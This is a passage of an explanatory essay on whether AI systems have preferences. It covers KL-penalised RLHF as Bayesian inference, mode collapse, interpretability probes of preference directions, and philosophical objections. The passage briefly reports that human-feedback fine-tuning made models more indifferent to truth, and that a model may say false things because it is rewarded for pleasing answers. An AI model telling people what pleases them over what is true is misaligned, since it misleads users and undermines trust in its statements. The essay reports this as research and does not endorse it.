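Nobody writes a table C for a language model. Developers first train a base model to predict text and then fine-tune it, often with reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this method, a second network learns to predict which of two replies people prefer, and the language model trains to produce replies that this network scores highly. A KL penalty discourages it from moving far from the base model. With π₀ for the base model, π for the fine-tuned one and *x* for a reply, training maximises

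$$E_{\pi}[r(x)] - \beta\, D_{KL}[\,\pi(x)\,\|\,\pi_0(x)\,]$$

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, explain what the penalty does. Without it, the best possible model would give only the replies with the highest reward, even if the reward captured people's preferences perfectly. With it, the best possible model is

$$\pi^*(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(x)\exp(r(x)/\beta)$$

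where *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. This is control as inference again. The base model is the prior, and the exponentiated reward is the probability that a reply is optimal. Here β is a temperature, so a lower value gives reward more influence.

Suppose the base model gives one reply a probability of 0.2 and another 0.8. The rewards are 1 and 0, and β is 0.5:

- First reply: 0.2 × exp(1/0.5) = 1.478
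- Second reply: 0.8 × exp(0) = 0.8
- Probability of the first reply: 1.478 / (1.478 + 0.8) = 0.65

At this point the objective is 0.41. The unchanged base model would score 0.20 because it earns little reward, and a model that always gives the first reply would also score about 0.20 because the penalty cancels most of its reward. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) shows that the best model is unique, and that any other model scores lower by β times its divergence from the target.

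Supposing success made the gambler count on luck, but this problem does not arise for the model, because it generates every word of its reply. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) proves the same equivalence for the whole trajectory of an agent. However, if a trajectory includes random events that the agent cannot control, this target also makes lucky events more probable, and no policy can produce it exactly.

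The target splits into a belief-like factor, π₀, and a preference-like factor, exp(*r*/β). Someone with both the base and fine-tuned models can separate these factors. The log-odds of the first reply rose from −1.39 to 0.61, and multiplying this increase of 2 by β gives the reward difference of 1. The fine-tuned model's replies alone are not enough to do this, because a base model that gave the first reply a probability of 0.65 would behave identically.

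π₀ is only loosely "belief-like". The base model's 0.2 is a prediction about which text comes next, but once the model writes the replies itself, this probability works more like the habit table E, which also multiplies an exponentiated score. Favouring 17 could be such a habit, because if every number from 1 to 30 gets the same reward, the target keeps the base model's proportions exactly.

Training without a KL penalty can make a model favour one answer more strongly than the reward explains. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) analyses an idealised case in which all correct answers earn the same reward. Whichever correct answer starts out most probable ends up with all the probability. If a model begins with 0.3 on one correct proof and 0.2 on another, it will come to give only the first. The training rewarded both proofs equally, though an observer might conclude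 that the model strongly prefers the first. Under a KL penalty, the target would keep them at a ratio of 3 to 2.

In practice, the penalty does not guarantee that a model reaches the target. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that the penalty only opposes the pressure towards a single outcome and needs careful tuning. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), explicit penalties often make little difference compared with stopping training early.

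Korbak and colleagues point out that developers can also aim for the target without changing the base model. The simplest way is to discard unacceptable replies and draw again. In the example, a program could keep the first reply whenever it is drawn, but keep the second only 13.5% of the time. The first reply would then make up 0.2/(0.2 + 0.8 × 0.135) = 0.65 of the output, the same as after fine-tuning. The filter stores the preference apart from the base model, and an engineer could replace it quickly. The fine-tuned network may or may not keep the two apart, and we cannot tell which from its replies.

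### Looking for preferences inside a language model

If we know what someone wants, we can often work out what they believe from what they do, and vice versa. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that we are often unsure of both with language models. In a conversation, a model's statements are also its only actions, so it might say something false because it believes it or because it is rewarded for saying something pleasing. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on human feedback made two older Llama models more indifferent to the truth in what they said. Behaviour can also mislead because an agent that keeps failing to reach a goal may have the goal but lack the ability, as *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) notes.

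Researchers have therefore looked at the models' internal activity. The best evidence against separate storage comes from Lu, Song and Wang (2025), in *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*. They asked a model whether it supported or opposed 175 statements on topics such as abortion, and found the main direction in which its activity varied. This direction was almost the same as the one that separated true from false statements about alphabetical order (correlation 0.995). When they pushed the activity along this direction, the model changed its answers to factual questions and produced arguments for the new answers. For example, it defended the false claim that "ice" comes before "house" by writing that "i" comes before "h".

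In a system with a separate preference term, C, changing what the agent prefers should not change what it believes about the alphabet. But supporting a policy and affirming a fact are both ways of agreeing, so the direction may represent agreement more than desire. The direction also tracked how positive single words were, which agreement doesn't obviously explain, but judging that "gain" is a positive word is different from wanting to gain something.

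Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, came closer to studying desire by having models choose which of two tasks to do. They found a direction in the models' internal activity that predicted these choices. In Gemma-3-27B, adding it to the text of one task and subtracting it from the other moved the chance of choosing the first task from about 1% to about 99%. The direction also separates true statements from false ones, so the model may be confusing truth with goodness. But Gilg and colleagues tested statements that the model was asked to make or had supposedly made, so the result may just show that an assistant trained to be honest prefers to say true things. In the larger Qwen-3.5-122B, the direction predicted choices but did not control them with the methods they tried.

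It is harder to say whether a preference survives contrary evidence. *The Value Axis* (Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey, 2026) describes a direction in Qwen3-8B that tracks whether the model is on course to succeed. Activity along this direction drops just before the model abandons an approach to a maths problem, so it follows the evidence, as a belief should. But training the model to pick a particular word, such as "grapefruit", raised the share of trials in which that word scored highest along the direction from 21% to 36.2%. Jiang and colleagues warn that the score seems to measure the model's confidence in its own course rather than how desirable the word is, because raising a word's score in the user's message did not make the model choose it more often.

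As a side effect of this training, the models wrote code with fewer comments when they had to use their preferred word in variable names. They did the same when Jiang and colleagues raised their confidence directly. Changing the models' preference therefore seems to have changed their confidence too, whereas an active inference planner that came to prefer grapefruit would not become more confident in its code.

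Other experiments give better evidence for independence. Gilg and colleagues found that telling a model "you adore cheese" raised its internal scores for tasks about cheese, and that the scores predicted how its choices would shift. Telling it to play an evil character reversed the usual ranking of harmless tasks above harmful ones. Neither instruction gave the model new information about the tasks. Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, changed a model's choices without any instruction. They attached a positive or negative pattern of activity to one of two meaningless "zones" and then switched the pattern off. The model's later choices between the zones shifted even when all the visible text was identical.

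The preferences in these experiments can therefore change without new information about the options, so they are not very stable. If one sentence can change which option a model ranks highest, it may be more accurate to attribute the preference to the character the model is playing than to the network.

In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied a model that had to fetch a key and open a door in a 9×9 grid. They estimated its beliefs from its internal activity and its preferences from its moves. They measured how much value each move lost compared with the best move, given those beliefs and preferences. The average loss was 0.467 when the model had to answer at once and 0.268 after it had reasoned, so reasoning brought its actions closer to what it seemed to prefer. In three examples, however, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked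 its path but tried to move that way regardless.

These figures depend on how well Okcu and colleagues estimated the preferences. Their estimates predicted 45% of the moves the model made after reasoning, compared with 25% for guessing among four directions, so part of the remaining loss may come from wrong estimates. The method also assigns values only to squares one move away, so it cannot show whether the model compared longer plans.

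The answers are clearer for a language agent, a program that wraps a language model in written goals, plans and memories. Such an agent stores its goals and beliefs as separate sentences, so a user can edit one without changing the other. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) concludes that, on many accounts of desire, systems like this can have beliefs and desires. But a written goal ranks plans only if the language model acts on it, and a model that can report a wall ahead and still steer the agent into it might also ignore a goal.

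### Seeking food without a preference for food

An agent can appear to want food even when nothing inside it represents food as good. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote (2026), in *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference*, placed simulated agents on a 5×5 grid with food sources that filled and emptied at random in two opposite corners. Each step used one unit of energy, a meal restored 15, and an agent could hold at most 30. Agents that ran out of energy died.

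One kind of agent had no preferred states. It followed the maximum occupancy principle, which scores a plan by how varied the agent's future actions will be. With five actions available, each step can contribute at most ln 5, or 1.61 nats. Each step counts for 1% less than the one before, so the highest possible total is 161 nats. A dead agent can only stay where it is, so its total is 0.

When these agents had more than 15 units of energy, they roamed the grid and moved between the food sources. At 15 or below, they headed for food, because starving would have left them with no choices to make. Someone watching would naturally say they got hungry and wanted to eat.

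Mylonas and Moreno-Bote cite Kiefer, who argues that both theories constrain the agent to stay alive. Kiefer considers the main difference to be that this constraint is explicit in active inference and only implicit in the maximum occupancy principle. One could reasonably reply that the agents want to keep their options open and want food as a means to that, but the desire for options is then part of the scoring rule, like the curiosity in expected free energy, and is not a desire for food. The two desires would lead to different choices if the agent could enter a cell with unlimited food and only one possible action. An agent that wanted food should go in, but an occupancy agent assigns life in the cell a value of 0, the same as death.

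The active inference agents in this study didn't prefer food either. Their C gave running out of energy a very low probability and treated all other states alike. When the agents followed their scores closely, they stayed beside one food source. When Mylonas and Moreno-Bote made the agents' choices random enough that they lived about as long as the occupancy agents, they travelled between the two sources 3.8 times per thousand steps, compared with 13.3 for the occupancy agents. So hungry-looking behaviour might come from a preference for food, an aversion to death or a liking for options, and telling these apart requires looking at more of what the agent does.

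Reading C is not enough to determine what a machine wants, because the planner also needs a number for the total penalty for dying. C assigned a probability of one in a million to having no energy, which implies a penalty of 1,382. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote used 100 instead, because agents with the higher penalty survived for a long time but hardly explored. A penalty of 100 is equivalent to C giving death a probability of 0.37. With a penalty of 0, agents whose choices were fairly random rated being nearly starved above being full. All three versions have the same C, so someone who read only C would have expected the same attitude to death from each. The vindicating reading therefore needs to be corrected to say that the exact form of a machine's wants is its whole scoring rule, of which C is one part.

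### Whose preference is it?

The scoring rule contains only what the designer put there. If the designer had chosen a preference for sawdust, the program would have run just as well, whereas a rat that stopped wanting food would die. Some philosophers and biologists think a preference is a system's own only if the system's continued existence depends on that preference.

The philosopher Kathryn Nave's book *A Drive to Survive* (2025) gives this objection some support. According to New Books Network, Nave argues that neither feedback control nor free energy minimisation is adequate to explain living organisms, which are inherently unstable. Penguin Random House describes the book's target as the idea that a living system survives by consistently showing the same "most likely" pattern of activity. On the podcast Brain Inspired, Nave defends an alternative called constraint closure, roughly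 the idea that the parts of an organism produce and maintain one another, which the parts of a thermostat and the tables of a planner do not do.

Pezzulo, Parr and colleagues (2024), in *Generating meaning*, draw a related contrast between organisms and generative AI. An organism uses its model to control the actions that keep it alive, so the model is constantly tested against the world, while generative AI systems learn passive models. They present this as a condition for genuine understanding, which is different from wanting. The contrast is also weaker for a language model that acts, like the one in Okcu and colleagues' grid, though that model lost nothing when it hit a wall.

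Giving a machine an energy level that can run out may not be enough for it to want something. *The Problem of Meaning* proposes that the imperative to minimise expected free energy could serve as an artificial agent's own norm, but it also considers the objection that such an agent would only be a model of autonomy. For example, when one of Mylonas and Moreno-Bote's agents starves, a variable reaches zero but the computer keeps running.

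People may think these systems want things anyway. Macrine (2026) argues in *The Embodied Hijack* that throughout human evolution, only self-maintaining living things could talk fluently and respond to what others did. Language models do both without being alive, and Macrine predicts that people will keep treating them as agents even when they know better. This is a good reason to distrust the impression that a chatbot wants something, but it does not affect an argument that starts from the machine's scoring rule.

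The main reply to the objection is that a preference has the same effects wherever it came from. Evolution gave the rat its preference for food, and the rat had no choice in it. Suppose two robots have identical tables, but an engineer wrote one robot's C and the other's emerged over thousands of generations of robots competing for electricity. Both will rank every plan and respond to a swapped lever in the same way. Anscombe said something similar about the shopping list, which guides what the man buys in the same way whether he wrote it or his wife gave it to him.

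Tying each preference to survival would also exclude many ordinary desires. Sue's life does not depend on whether the 49ers win, and a hunger striker wants something that endangers their own. A defender could answer that only the system as a whole has to maintain itself, and it can then want anything. This version does exclude today's planners and language models. But a robot might have to find its own electricity and repair its own parts until its owner plugs it into the mains and hires a mechanic. Its preferences would still rank plans the same way. It would be strange to conclude that it had stopped wanting things, although it would have much less to lose if it failed to get them.
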